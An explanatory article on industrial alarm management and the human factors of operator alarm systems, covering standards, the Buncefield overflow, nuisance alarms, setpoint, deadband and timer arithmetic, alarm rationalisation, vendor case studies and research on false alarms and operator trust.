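# Alarm management and the human factors evaluation of operator alarm systems in process industries

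## What an alarm is and what the operator must do with it

Alarm management is the practice of deciding which faults in an industrial plant should trigger an alarm, designing those alarms, and keeping them useful as the plant changes. It matters most in the process industries (oil refining, chemicals, pipelines, power generation), where a few operators in a control room run equipment they mostly cannot see. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines and procedures, test whether an alarm system helps the operators. The European Union's 2012 directive on major-accident hazards, Seveso III, requires a hazardous site's safety management system to cover alarm management.

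A plant can cut its alarms without its operators doing any better. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a talk by an engineering company that sells alarm consultancy, describes a gas plant in Egypt where a redesign cut the load from 400 alarms in ten minutes to 8. Shutdowns fell from 25 a year to 6. The number of shutdowns is a better measure of operator performance than the number of alarms, but a plant can shut down less often for many reasons, and ABB did not report whether operators noticed faults sooner or chose better responses.

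### The control room

A typical control room has a few operators on each shift and often a supervisor. They talk by radio to colleagues out on the plant. Each operator sits at a console, a bank of screens covering one part of the plant. The screens belong to the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system through which operators watch and control the plant. They show schematics of tanks, pumps and pipes with live readings, graphs of recent temperatures and pressures, and a list of alarms. The operator can also use the screens to open a valve, start a pump or change the temperature that an automatic controller holds.

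Besides answering alarms, operators start and stop equipment, move product between tanks, adjust production, prepare equipment for maintenance and brief the next shift. They also look for faults unprompted. In *Alarm initiated activities*, a review of research on how operators handle alarms, Stanton repeats Bainbridge's list of three ways operators find a fault: they respond to an alarm, they think of something worth checking, or they notice something odd while doing something else. Even an operator who touches nothing may be busy. In experiments Stanton reviews, Moray and Rotenberg tracked people's eye movements and found that they examined a fault many times before acting on it. An alarm therefore usually interrupts other work, and Stanton notes that, ironically, an alarm that succeeds in attracting the operator's attention also distracts them from another part of the job.

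### Alarms and status messages

The international standard IEC 62682 defines an alarm as a sound, a visual signal or both that alerts the operator to "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". The need for a timely response is mainly what distinguishes an alarm from a status message. If an operator stops a pump, "pump stopped" is a status message, and ABB advises against presenting such normal events as alarms. If the same pump stops by itself and someone has to start the spare within minutes to keep a reactor cool, the stop should trigger an alarm.

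The definition that ABB quotes from EEMUA 191, the main British guide, leaves out the timely response. Under the principles published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out before the condition gets worse. Engineers can therefore test a proposed alarm by asking an operator what he or she would do if it went off, and how soon. If the answer is "nothing", the signal does not belong in the alarm system.

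Information that does not qualify as an alarm can be presented in many other places. An alert is any notification from a monitoring system, whether or not it meets the definition of an alarm. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the current edition of the British guide, uses "alert" more narrowly and treats alerts, events and prompts as similar to alarms but separate from them.

### One alarm from start to finish

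A tank receives petrol from a pipeline, and a gauge sends the level to the DCS. An engineer has chosen a setpoint, the value at which the alarm triggers, a little above the level at which a delivery should end. If the delivery does not end and the level passes the setpoint, the DCS annunciates the alarm, or presents it to the operator. A horn sounds and a new line flashes in the alarm list, showing the tank's name, the time and a priority. When the operator presses a button to acknowledge the alarm, the horn stops and the flashing turns steady. The petrol is still rising, however, and according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), the indicator stays lit until the condition returns to normal.

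The operator then has to work out why the level is high. The delivery may have overrun, a colleague may have opened the valve to the wrong tank, the pump that empties the tank may have failed, or the gauge may be wrong. Stanton works through a similar case, in which a pump overheats while filling a tank. The cause could be a fault in the pump, an empty supply vessel, a blocked or leaking pipe, or a closed valve. The alarm identifies the pump, but the cause may well be a valve that nobody opened.

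After deciding on the cause, the operator acts, perhaps by closing the inlet valve, sending the petrol to another tank or telephoning the pipeline company to stop pumping. The operator then watches to see whether the action worked. In this tank, closing the valve stops the level from rising but doesn't lower it. The alarm clears once someone has pumped out enough petrol to bring the level below the setpoint by a margin called the deadband. This margin keeps the alarm from switching on and off when the reading fluctuates around the setpoint.

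Stanton divides alarm handling into six stages: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. IEC 62682 uses a simpler model of detecting, diagnosing and responding. In practice, operators do not always follow these stages in order. The control desk engineers whose accounts Stanton draws on said they quickly judged whether to ignore an alarm, watch it, deal with it superficially or investigate it. Even when they suspected that an alarm needed investigation, they might first try a correction to see what happened, and look for the cause only if the alarm did not clear. This is often sensible, since most alarms are routine, but it means that a fast response does not prove a correct diagnosis. *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017), a magazine article on operator response, describes it as comparatively rare for operators to know what to do and then do the wrong thing, such as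 turning the wrong valve. If that is right, most of the difficulty lies in noticing alarms and understanding them.

An alarm needs a working sensor. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. According to the official investigation, COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the tank had a gauge for staff to monitor and an independent high-level switch to stop the filling automatically. Brazier's *Buncefield why did it happen* (2011) quotes the finding that the gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable, so nothing could alert the control room. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, records that at 3:00 in the morning the gauge showed a steady level at two-thirds of capacity while petrol kept arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour, and that the tank overflowed at 5:20. The resulting vapour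 later exploded.

A level that stands still during a delivery is a sign of a fault, and the gauging system had a function that could detect this. Operators could enter how they intended a tank's level to move, and the system would raise an alarm if it did something else. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports that this function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night and that operators had not been using it as they should. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that staff could not trust the gauges, so for the one filling line over which they had some control, they used the empty space and the filling rate to calculate when a tank would be nearly full, and set an alarm clock.

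### How much time the operator has

Process safety time is the time between the event that starts a dangerous deviation and the hazardous event itself. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* takes this definition from the functional safety standard IEC 61508-2. The definition assumes that no safety function acts during this time. The operator never has all of it to respond, because some passes before the alarm sounds.

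Suppose that a tank fills at the Buncefield rate of 550 cubic metres an hour and has 440 cubic metres of space above the level at which the delivery should have ended. (Apart from the filling rate, these numbers are only illustrative.) The process safety time is 440 divided by 550, or 0.8 hours, which is 48 minutes. If the alarm setpoint lies 110 cubic metres above the proper level, 12 minutes pass before the alarm. If an automatic trip closes the inlet once 330 cubic metres have gone in, it acts at 36 minutes. The operator has the 24 minutes between them, and everything must fit inside:

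detection + diagnosis + action + response of the process ≤ time from alarm to trip

The last item on the left is easy to forget. It can take time for a large valve to close or for a pipeline company to stop its pumps.

Whether 24 minutes is enough depends on what else the operator is dealing with. The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes on average to evaluate a situation, correct it and see the reading reverse. Moray and Rotenberg found that people prefer to deal with faults one at a time and tend to finish one before starting the next. With two other alarms ahead of the tank's, at ten minutes each, the operator would finish with the tank 30 minutes after its alarm, six minutes after the trip had shut the inlet. With three alarms ahead and no trip, the tank would overflow. An engineer who times one response in a quiet control room will therefore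 underestimate the time needed when the operator is busy. A lower setpoint would give the operator more time, but the alarm would also sound during ordinary deliveries that run slightly over.

Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, guidance written for British high-hazard industries, calls for sites that rely on people to answer high-priority alarms to analyse whether those people can detect, diagnose, plan and act in the time available. Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* warns that power failures, major trips and extreme weather can leave a team so busy that it struggles to detect, diagnose or respond to further problems.

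### Alarms as a layer of protection

Some alarms only protect product quality or reduce wear on a pump. Companies include others in their safety calculations as safeguards against disaster, and for these, engineers use the concept of an independent protection layer. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines this as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its bad outcome, unaffected by the event that started the scenario or by any other layer. The entry also requires reliability, auditing, access security and control of changes, among other things.

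When an alarm serves as a layer of protection, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the sensor, the annunciator, the operator's response and the equipment the operator acts through as parts of that layer. If any one of them fails, the whole layer fails. The layer must also be independent of the fault it protects against. If a delivery overruns because the level gauge has stuck, an alarm that takes its reading from the same gauge offers no protection.

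HSE sorts these alarms by how far they reduce risk. One class reduces it by a factor of up to ten, which corresponds to failing at least one in every ten times the plant needs the alarm. Where a company claims a larger factor, HSE treats the alarm and the operator as part of a safety instrumented system, the kind of system that normally shuts a plant down automatically, and refers to the standard for such systems, IEC 61511. Both classes are "highly managed alarms", which get more documentation, training and testing than other alarms. The claimed risk reduction depends most on the operator's reliability, but HSE does not state what reliability to assume. It leaves the matter out of scope because methods for estimating human reliability need expert application and are open to user error.

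### Why there are so many

Until the 1970s, according to ABB, operators ran process plants from local control rooms with panels of instruments and lights. Each alarm took up panel space, and somebody had to specify it, wire it and pay for it, so every alarm needed a justification and there were few of them. The operator saw everything at once and could often recognise a fault from the pattern of lights. In a modern DCS, an engineer can add an alarm with a mouse click at almost no cost, and ABB observes that plants came to use alarms for all sorts of indications and notifications unrelated to abnormal conditions. Operators also now see only what a few screens can show at a time.

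Panels had drawbacks too. Stanton notes in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that operators can easily miss a new light on a large panel when their attention is on another part of it, and that once they accept the alarm, it looks like every other lit alarm, so the order of events is lost. But panels had a built-in limit, because the cost of each light forced a discussion about whether the operator needed it. When software removed that cost, nothing replaced the discussion.

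### The guidance and its current editions

Much of the published guidance is an attempt to bring that discussion back. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first issued its Publication 191 in 1999, and says that alarm system users developed it with input from HSE. EEMUA revised it in 2007, 2013 and 2024. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the fourth edition, released that December, brings the terminology into line with the international standards and adds material on remote sites.

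In the United States, the International Society of Automation (ISA) published its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62682 in 2014 and a second edition in December 2022. According to ISA, its committee's leaders also led the work on the first IEC edition, which the committee then used as the starting point for its 2016 revision. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) makes minor technical changes based on the 2016 ISA text, such as including packaged systems, for example a compressor supplied with its own controls.

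A third edition of ISA-18.2 does not seem to have been published. ISA announced that work on it would begin in 2023, but in July 2026 the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed the 2016 edition, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, as the most recent. The documents also differ in force. IEC 62682 contains requirements, and HSE recognises its British edition as relevant good practice. EEMUA 191 contains no mandatory requirements, so, as ABB points out, nobody can claim to comply with it.

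The standards organise alarm management as a lifecycle. A company first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that sets out its definitions, principles and responsibilities. Engineers identify possible alarms from hazard studies and plant drawings, then put each one through rationalisation, the review that justifies it and records its cause, consequence, response and priority. Detailed design sets the setpoint, deadband and display, and implementation includes testing and training. Once the alarms are in operation, maintenance staff test and repair them, while the company monitors the system's performance and sends poor alarms back for another review. Every alteration goes through management of change, and periodic audits check the whole process. A new plant starts with the philosophy, but an existing one can start with monitoring or an audit. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that the performance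 of any alarm system will deteriorate without this continuing work.

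## How nuisance alarms arise and how they are removed

A nuisance alarm annunciates needlessly, too often, or for longer than is useful. An engineer can fix some in minutes by changing a setting. Others should never have been alarms, and for those someone has to ask what the operator is supposed to do in response.

*An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a 300-megawatt generating unit at a coal-fired power station in Shandong, China. Engineers had put alarms on 1,942 of the 24,079 variables that the control system measured. In March 2014 the unit produced an average of 119 alarms every ten minutes, and the lowest count in any ten minutes was 19.

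### Where nuisance alarms come from

A chattering alarm repeatedly switches on and off within a short time. This usually happens when a variable runs close to its setpoint and random noise moves the reading back and forth across it. One alarm at the Shandong plant compared the hottest and coldest of 54 temperature sensors on a generator's outlet pipes, and triggered when the difference exceeded 8 degrees. A stray reading from any of the 54 could widen the difference, so it was much noisier than a single sensor's reading. In one hour the alarm went off 105 times, never for more than about two seconds. Wang and colleagues cite one estimate that chattering alarms make up 10% to 60% of annunciations, and an analysis of 75 alarm systems in which the average was above 70%.

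Standing alarms, which stay active for a long time, often come from idle equipment. A low-flow alarm can warn of a blockage while a pump is running, but if operators stop the pump, the alarm stays on until they restart it. At the Shandong plant, shutting down a feedwater pump set off its low-flow alarm, although nobody needed to respond. The remedy is to let the alarm sound only when the pump is running, a simple case of state-based alarming. Other standing alarms report real faults that nobody has repaired. The IChemE Safety Centre treats a long list of "stale" alarms, active for about 24 hours, as a possible sign of poor maintenance or operation outside safe limits, so an engineer should not delete an alarm just because it is old.

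Duplicate alarms are easier to spot. The Shandong plant had three sensors measuring the temperature of its main steam, each with its own high and low alarm. The operator got three alarms when the steam was too hot, and a false alarm when noise pushed a single sensor over the limit. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the three measurements into one high alarm and one low alarm, which an engineer could do by basing both on the middle reading.

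Duplicate alarms are harder to define when one fault disturbs several parts of a plant. Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, calls all alarms with the same underlying cause redundant. Wang and colleagues regard many of them as correct, since each indicates a real deviation that may need attention. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate chemical processes, notes that by the time several alarms appear together, the automatic controllers may already have reached their limits trying to compensate. It would then be a mistake either to treat each alarm as a separate job or to discard all but one.

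Other nuisance alarms require no response from the operator. The Shandong plant had more than 100 control loops, which automatically held variables such as flow or temperature steady, and each loop had an alarm for switching from automatic to manual. Usually an operator had made the switch and already knew about it. Sometimes, though, the control system forces a loop into manual, and the operator needs to find out why. Wang and colleagues propose keeping an alarm for forced switches and removing the one for switches made by operators.

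### Moving the setpoint

Moving a noisy alarm's setpoint further from normal operation reduces false alarms but leads to more missed and late ones. Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (2011), define a false alarm as one raised when nothing is abnormal, and a missed alarm as one not raised when there is a fault. For an alarm that compares each reading with a setpoint, the false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that cross it, and the missed-alarm rate is the share of readings during a fault that do not. Detection delay is the time between the start of the fault and the alarm.

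Suppose that a temperature is normally 100 degrees and a fault raises it to 103. In both conditions the reading carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree, which means that about two-thirds of readings fall within 1 degree of the true value. If q is the missed-alarm rate and the readings are independent, Adnan and colleagues' formula for the average delay is q/(1 − q) readings. The temperatures here are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

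| Setpoint (degrees) | False-alarm rate | Missed-alarm rate | Average delay (readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| 101.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| 102 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.19 |
| 103 | 0.1% | 50% | 1.0 |

Raising the setpoint from 101 to 103 nearly eliminates false crossings, but half the readings during a real fault then look normal. Even a low false-alarm rate can mean a lot of alarms. If the system takes a reading every second, a setpoint of 102 produces about 1,900 false alarms a day, and even 103 produces more than 100. The false-alarm rate is a share of readings, but whether operators go on trusting alarms depends more on the share of alarms that are false.

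For simplicity, Adnan and colleagues choose the setpoint at which the two error rates are equal, 101.5 in this example. That choice makes sense if a false alarm and a missed alarm do about the same harm. Missing an overflow from a petrol tank does much more harm than a false alarm, so an engineer would accept more false alarms to avoid it.

Sometimes no fixed setpoint works. At the Shandong plant, the water level in the boiler fell sharply and operators demanded more flow from the feedwater pump. The flow passed its high setpoint of 560 tonnes an hour and set off the alarm, although the pump was responding as the operators had asked. The motor current had risen in proportion to the flow, as it should in a healthy pump. Wang and colleagues suggest a setpoint that changes with the motor current. It could also detect faults that fixed limits miss, such as when a pump draws a lot of current but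 delivers little water while each reading stays within its own limits.

### Deadbands

For a high alarm with setpoint L and deadband h, *OperAItor* uses this rule:

alarm starts when the reading ≥ L

alarm clears when the reading < L − h

Suppose the temperature has drifted up to 102 degrees, exactly at the setpoint, with the same noise as before. With no deadband, each reading has an even chance of being over the limit, and a new alarm starts every four seconds on average. A deadband of 2 degrees lengthens the average interval to 46 seconds, and one of 3 degrees lengthens it to about 12 minutes. These figures follow from Adnan and colleagues' model for independent readings, in which the number of new alarms per reading is ab/(a + b), where a is the chance that a reading reaches L and b is the chance that it falls below L − h. A wider deadband makes b smaller, so new alarms start less often.

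However, the alarm is on for a larger share of the time, a/(a + b), which is 99.7% with the 3-degree deadband. That is fine if 102 degrees is too hot, but otherwise the engineer has turned a chattering alarm into a standing one.

A deadband also does little about stray readings when the variable is well away from its setpoint. With the true temperature at 100 degrees, any single reading above 102 still starts an alarm, and a 2-degree deadband cuts the daily total only from about 1,920 alarms to 1,880. A deadband delays the clearing of an alarm, but by Adnan and colleagues' formula it does not delay the start, on average, unless the engineer also moves the setpoint. They nevertheless list a later alarm among the drawbacks of deadbands.

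### Delay timers

Stray readings are the job of a delay timer, a rule that a condition must persist for a set time before an alarm starts or clears. Suppose that each reading has a probability of 0.05 of falsely crossing the limit, and that the alarm needs three crossings in a row. If the readings are independent, the probability that any three consecutive readings all cross is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

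That is one in 8,000. At one reading a second, the timer cuts false alarms from about 4,100 a day to about ten, but it delays the alarm for a real fault by at least two readings. Two seconds hardly matter for a slowly filling tank, but if readings are taken every five minutes, the same rule delays the alarm by at least ten minutes.

*Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) applies such a rule to a machine-learning detector of slugs, the surges of liquid that can form in a pipeline carrying oil and gas. The detector classifies the flow every five minutes, and the system raises an alert only after consecutive positive results. The paper suggests starting with two to four. This delays the alert by 5 to 15 minutes compared with one raised on the first positive result, which leaves the operator less time to respond.

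Many timers delay clearing as well as starting. Wang and Chen, in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation* (2014), give formulas for a timer that needs m consecutive readings in either direction. With p as the probability that a normal reading crosses the limit:

A = p^(m−1) × [1 − (1 − p)^m]

B = (1 − p)^(m−1) × [1 − p^m]

false-alarm rate = A / (A + B)

For p = 0.05 and m = 3 this comes to about 0.0004, roughly three times the 0.000125 above, because a false alarm now stays on until three normal readings in a row have cleared it. The missed-alarm rate has the same formula, with p replaced by q, the probability that a reading during a fault fails to cross the limit. The average delay, counted from the first faulty reading up to and including the one that raises the alarm, is:

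average delay = [1 − (1 − q)^m] / [q × (1 − q)^m]

If q is close to zero, the delay is about m readings. For a faint fault, the delay grows very quickly as m increases, because a single normal-looking reading resets the count. In the earlier temperature example, q is 0.159 with a setpoint of 102 degrees, and the average delay is 4.3 readings for a three-reading timer and 193 for a 20-reading timer. With the setpoint at 103 degrees, q is 0.5 and the 20-reading timer has an average delay of about two million readings, which is 24 days at one reading a second, even though the fault is present the whole time.

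An engineer therefore has to choose the setpoint and the timer together. Adnan and colleagues first find the shortest timer that meets the limits on false and missed alarms, then the longest one that meets the limit on delay. Any timer between the two meets all the limits. If the first is longer than the second, no timer does, and at least one limit has to be relaxed. In their simulated example, lengthening the timer from one reading to five cut the rates of both false and missed alarms from about 25% to 1%, but increased the average delay from a fraction of a reading to several readings.

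### When the readings are not independent

All these formulas assume that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the reading before. Real process measurements often break this assumption, because liquid sloshes in a tank, a valve hunts around its target, or a temperature that is slightly high now will probably still be slightly high a second later. In these cases, a second crossing of the alarm limit adds little evidence that anything is wrong.

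Suppose that after one false crossing, the next reading has a 0.8 probability of crossing too. The probability of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, which is 256 times the figure for independent readings, even though the overall probability that any single reading crosses is still 0.05. An engineer who relies on formulas that assume independence will choose a timer that is too short, and the alarm will still chatter.

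A water heater at the Shandong plant had this problem. Its level oscillated around the alarm setpoint, which produced 244 alarms in 24 hours. Only 101 of them came less than 20 seconds after the previous alarm, so a 20-second timer would have left many of the rest. No operator responded to any of them, and according to Wang and Chen the alarm had been chattering since the plant started up more than six months earlier. Their method checks whether the alarms come at regular intervals. If they do, it lengthens the timer to the average interval plus a margin for variation, up to the longest delay the plant can accept.

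A timer is not always the right fix. Wang and colleagues mention an alarm that came and went every 43 minutes because a controller kept switching something on and off. A timer long enough to bridge those cycles would make the alarm useless, so it is better to fix the controller. Testing a proposed timer on recorded plant data is safer than relying on the formulas, because the data contain whatever correlation the process actually has.

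### Finding the alarms that chatter

A plant with thousands of alarms needs a way to find the chattering ones automatically. A rule of thumb in ISA-18.2 starts with alarms that repeat more than three times a minute. Kondaveeti and colleagues turned it into a chattering index, which Wang and Chen set out as:

index = Σ(n_r / r) / Σ n_r

Here r is the run length, roughly the number of seconds between successive annunciations of an alarm, and n_r is the number of times that run length occurs. The index is therefore the average of 1/r. Three alarms a minute is one every 20 seconds, so the cutoff is 1/20, or 0.05.

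Wang and Chen found the index unreliable in practice. An alarm with two run lengths of 20 seconds fails, but one with run lengths of 20 and 21 seconds has an index of 0.0488, just under the cutoff, and passes. An alarm that comes on for a second, then for another second an hour later, has a very long run length and scores well, even though it is useless. The index also doesn't identify which individual annunciations to remove.

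They propose looking instead at how long each alarm lasts and how long it stays off. They count an alarm as chattering if either time is under 20 seconds, because an operator could hardly have acted and changed the process that quickly. By this test, all 1,117 annunciations of the 54-sensor temperature alarm in one day were chatter. None lasted as long as six seconds, so a six-second timer would have removed them all, with much less delay than the default 20 seconds.

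### Rationalising one alarm

No timer will help an alarm that has no response. For that, a company needs a team to carry out rationalisation. AIChE's magazine article on operator response includes the time to respond in each alarm's record. For the high-level alarm on the petrol tank from the previous section, the record might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The delivery has overrun, a valve to the wrong tank is open, the pump that empties the tank has failed, or the gauge is wrong |
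| Confirmation | Compare the level with the filling rate and the time since the delivery began |
| Consequence | The trip closes the inlet; if the trip fails, petrol overflows and the vapour may explode |
| Response | Close the inlet valve, send the petrol to another tank, or tell the pipeline company to stop pumping |
| Time available | 24 minutes from alarm to trip |
| Priority | Medium |

AIChE bases an alarm's priority on the severity of the consequence and the time available. A company might reserve high priority for severe consequences less than ten minutes away, and give medium priority to those that leave more time. The alarm on this tank would then have medium priority. But if the team assumes that the trip will work, the consequence is only an interrupted delivery and the priority drops to low. The alarm philosophy has to settle such questions in advance, or two teams on the same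 site will give different priorities to the same kind of alarm. Wang and colleagues found that most published methods of setting priorities are qualitative, and that very few calculate priority from quantities such as the process safety time and the probability and impact of the hazard.

The records also help identify duplicate alarms. If the tank has a second alarm slightly higher up and the two records match, one of the alarms is probably unnecessary. Wang and colleagues cite a report of industrial sites with more than 15,000 configured alarms, of which rationalisation removed over half.

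Operators do not need an alarm's whole record on their screens, because information they already know from training adds noise. AIChE recommends showing them only what is unusual about the alarm's cause, response or consequence, and how to confirm that the alarm is real.

Reviewing thousands of alarms this way takes a team of specialists a long time. The IChemE Safety Centre therefore accepts that an existing plant may begin with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily. It recommends a full rationalisation if the figures are still poor after that, or if the priorities are badly out of balance. It also suggests replaying the past month or year of alarms with the proposed changes applied, which is an easy way to estimate how many alarms would remain, though not how operators would have responded to them.

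### How many alarms should be high priority

The Safety Centre's target for annunciated alarms is about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. Operators use priorities to decide which alarm to answer first, which they can't do if half the list is marked urgent. According to the Safety Centre, a larger share of high-priority alarms means either that the plant is "grossly unsafe" or that somebody has assigned the priorities wrongly.

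The mix is useful for diagnosis but is a poor goal, because an engineer could meet it by relabelling alarms without considering their consequences. It also doesn't reflect the total number of alarms. A plant with 10,000 alarms a day could have the recommended mix and still have 500 high-priority alarms. Removing nuisance alarms can even make the mix look worse. Suppose a plant has 1,000 alarms a day in the recommended proportions, and engineers remove 600 low-priority alarms that were only chatter. The 50 high-priority alarms are now 12.5% of the total, although nothing has become more dangerous and the operators have fewer alarms to read.

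### The Petromidia refinery

Emerson (2026), which makes control systems and alarm software, announced that it had helped the Petromidia refinery in Romania cut its alarms by more than 95%. The refinery had been producing over two million alarms a month in normal operation, or about 460 every ten minutes across the site. That fell to fewer than 50,000 a month, or under 12 every ten minutes.

The method consisted largely of finding "bad actors", the alarms that occur most often or stand longest. Emerson's software collected alarm records from the DCS and ranked these alarms, and engineers checked proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression against plant data. A case study from Emerson (2026) reports that a fairly small number of alarms caused a disproportionate share of the load, and attributes most of the reduction to removing nuisance alarms and alarms that required no action.

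A fall from two million alarms a month to 50,000 is far too large to dismiss, even if the starting figure is rough. The refinery had kept only four to five days of alarm history before the project, and Emerson does not explain how it calculated the monthly total. The claim that alarm rates now meet EEMUA 191 is weaker, because the case study gives an average of about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes but quotes EEMUA's recommendation as no more than one in steady operation.

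Emerson also announced that the project "increased operator effectiveness", but neither document reports any measurement of operator performance, such as response times, counts of faults noticed or missed, or a comparison of how operators handled disturbances before and after. The claim rests on the fall in alarms and a statement from the refinery's process engineering director that operators can now respond more effectively. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* repeats the alarm figures and attributes them to Emerson, so it is not independent confirmation. The article also reports record production in 2025, but the refinery's parent company credits that mainly to a separate system that adjusts the process automatically.

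Fewer alarms very probably made the operators' work easier, since nobody could read 460 alarms every ten minutes. But engineers can reduce alarms either by removing chatter or by delaying real alarms and making them less frequent, and a monthly total doesn't show which they did. Emerson published no missed-alarm rate or detection delay for the new settings.

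## How unreliable alarms change operators' responses

Operators seldom know an alarm's false-alarm rate, but they learn from experience how often the alarm is right. The share of alarms that correspond to a real problem is called the positive predictive value (PPV), and it can be very low even when the detector is accurate.

### Why an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms

Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that a detector catches 99% of faults and falsely flags 1% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, of which the detector catches 99. There are also 99,900 normal checks, of which it flags 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. The general formula is:

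PPV = (h × b) / [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate (the share of checks in which a fault is present), h is the share of faults the detector detects, and f is the false-alarm rate.

Catching every fault would barely raise the PPV, because it would add only one real alarm to the 99. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1%, perhaps with a delay timer, would raise the PPV to about 50%, with about 100 false alarms and 99 real ones.

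The PPV also depends on how often the plant has faults. If better maintenance halves the number of faults, fewer than 5% of the same detector's alarms are real. Meyer and Bitan made this point in the title of their 2002 article, *Why better operators receive worse warnings*.

People find this calculation hard, but counts make it easier. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians got it right in 10% of cases when given probabilities, and in 46% when given counts like those above.

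### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people answer later ones slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) notes in its review of earlier work that people who distrust an alarm spend time verifying it, so some of the delay is sensible.

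In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task made a modest difference. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) published the result as an article, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

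Matching the response rate to an alarm's reliability is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of an alarm's activations are true, a person who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases and leaves a quarter of the true ones unanswered. Answering every activation would be the right choice 75% of the time.

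If an alarm is right only 25% of the time, ignoring it altogether also gives 75% correct choices, but every fault goes unanswered. Counting correct choices therefore makes sense only if both kinds of error cost the same. Otherwise, it pays to answer an alarm when:

PPV × cost of a missed fault > (1 − PPV) × cost of a needless response

When an alarm has a PPV of 9%, answering it is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than about ten times as bad as responding needlessly. An overflowing petrol tank is far worse than that, so an operator should answer its alarm even if nine in ten of those alarms are false.

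Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found less matching than Bliss did. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. When an alarm marked a container as faulty, a student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, and could not check whether the alarm was right. In every group, the detector caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs from 10% to 90%. The students learned these odds by practising with feedback, and the experimenters then showed them the figures.

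By the second half of the experiment, the group whose alarms had a PPV of 10% answered about 16% of them, while the 70% and 90% groups answered almost all. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost all. A control room's average response rate may therefore be a poor guide to how an individual operator will respond.

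Manzey and colleagues conclude that if more than half of the alarms are true and nobody can check them, a company might as well automate the response, since people will answer nearly every alarm anyway. That may be reasonable when the response is to rework a container, but much less so when it is to shut down a refinery unit, where even one false alarm in ten would be expensive.

### Compliance and reliance

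An alarm's silence also influences what operators do. Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. An operator who cannot rely on silence has to keep watching the instruments, which leaves less attention for other work.

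In Meyer's analysis, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed alarms should reduce reliance. If so, lowering a setpoint to avoid missing faults gives operators more reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds, but also more reason to assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, another had an aid that was always right, and the other two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

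| Aid | Average response time, all failures | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | (no alarms) |
| Always right | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |

Students whose aid often missed failures responded to its rare alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid, so the misses had not reduced their compliance. False alarms seem to have reduced both compliance and reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick while it was silent. Yet they tracked the target much less accurately than students with the perfect aid, even in trials without an alarm or a failure. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no aid.

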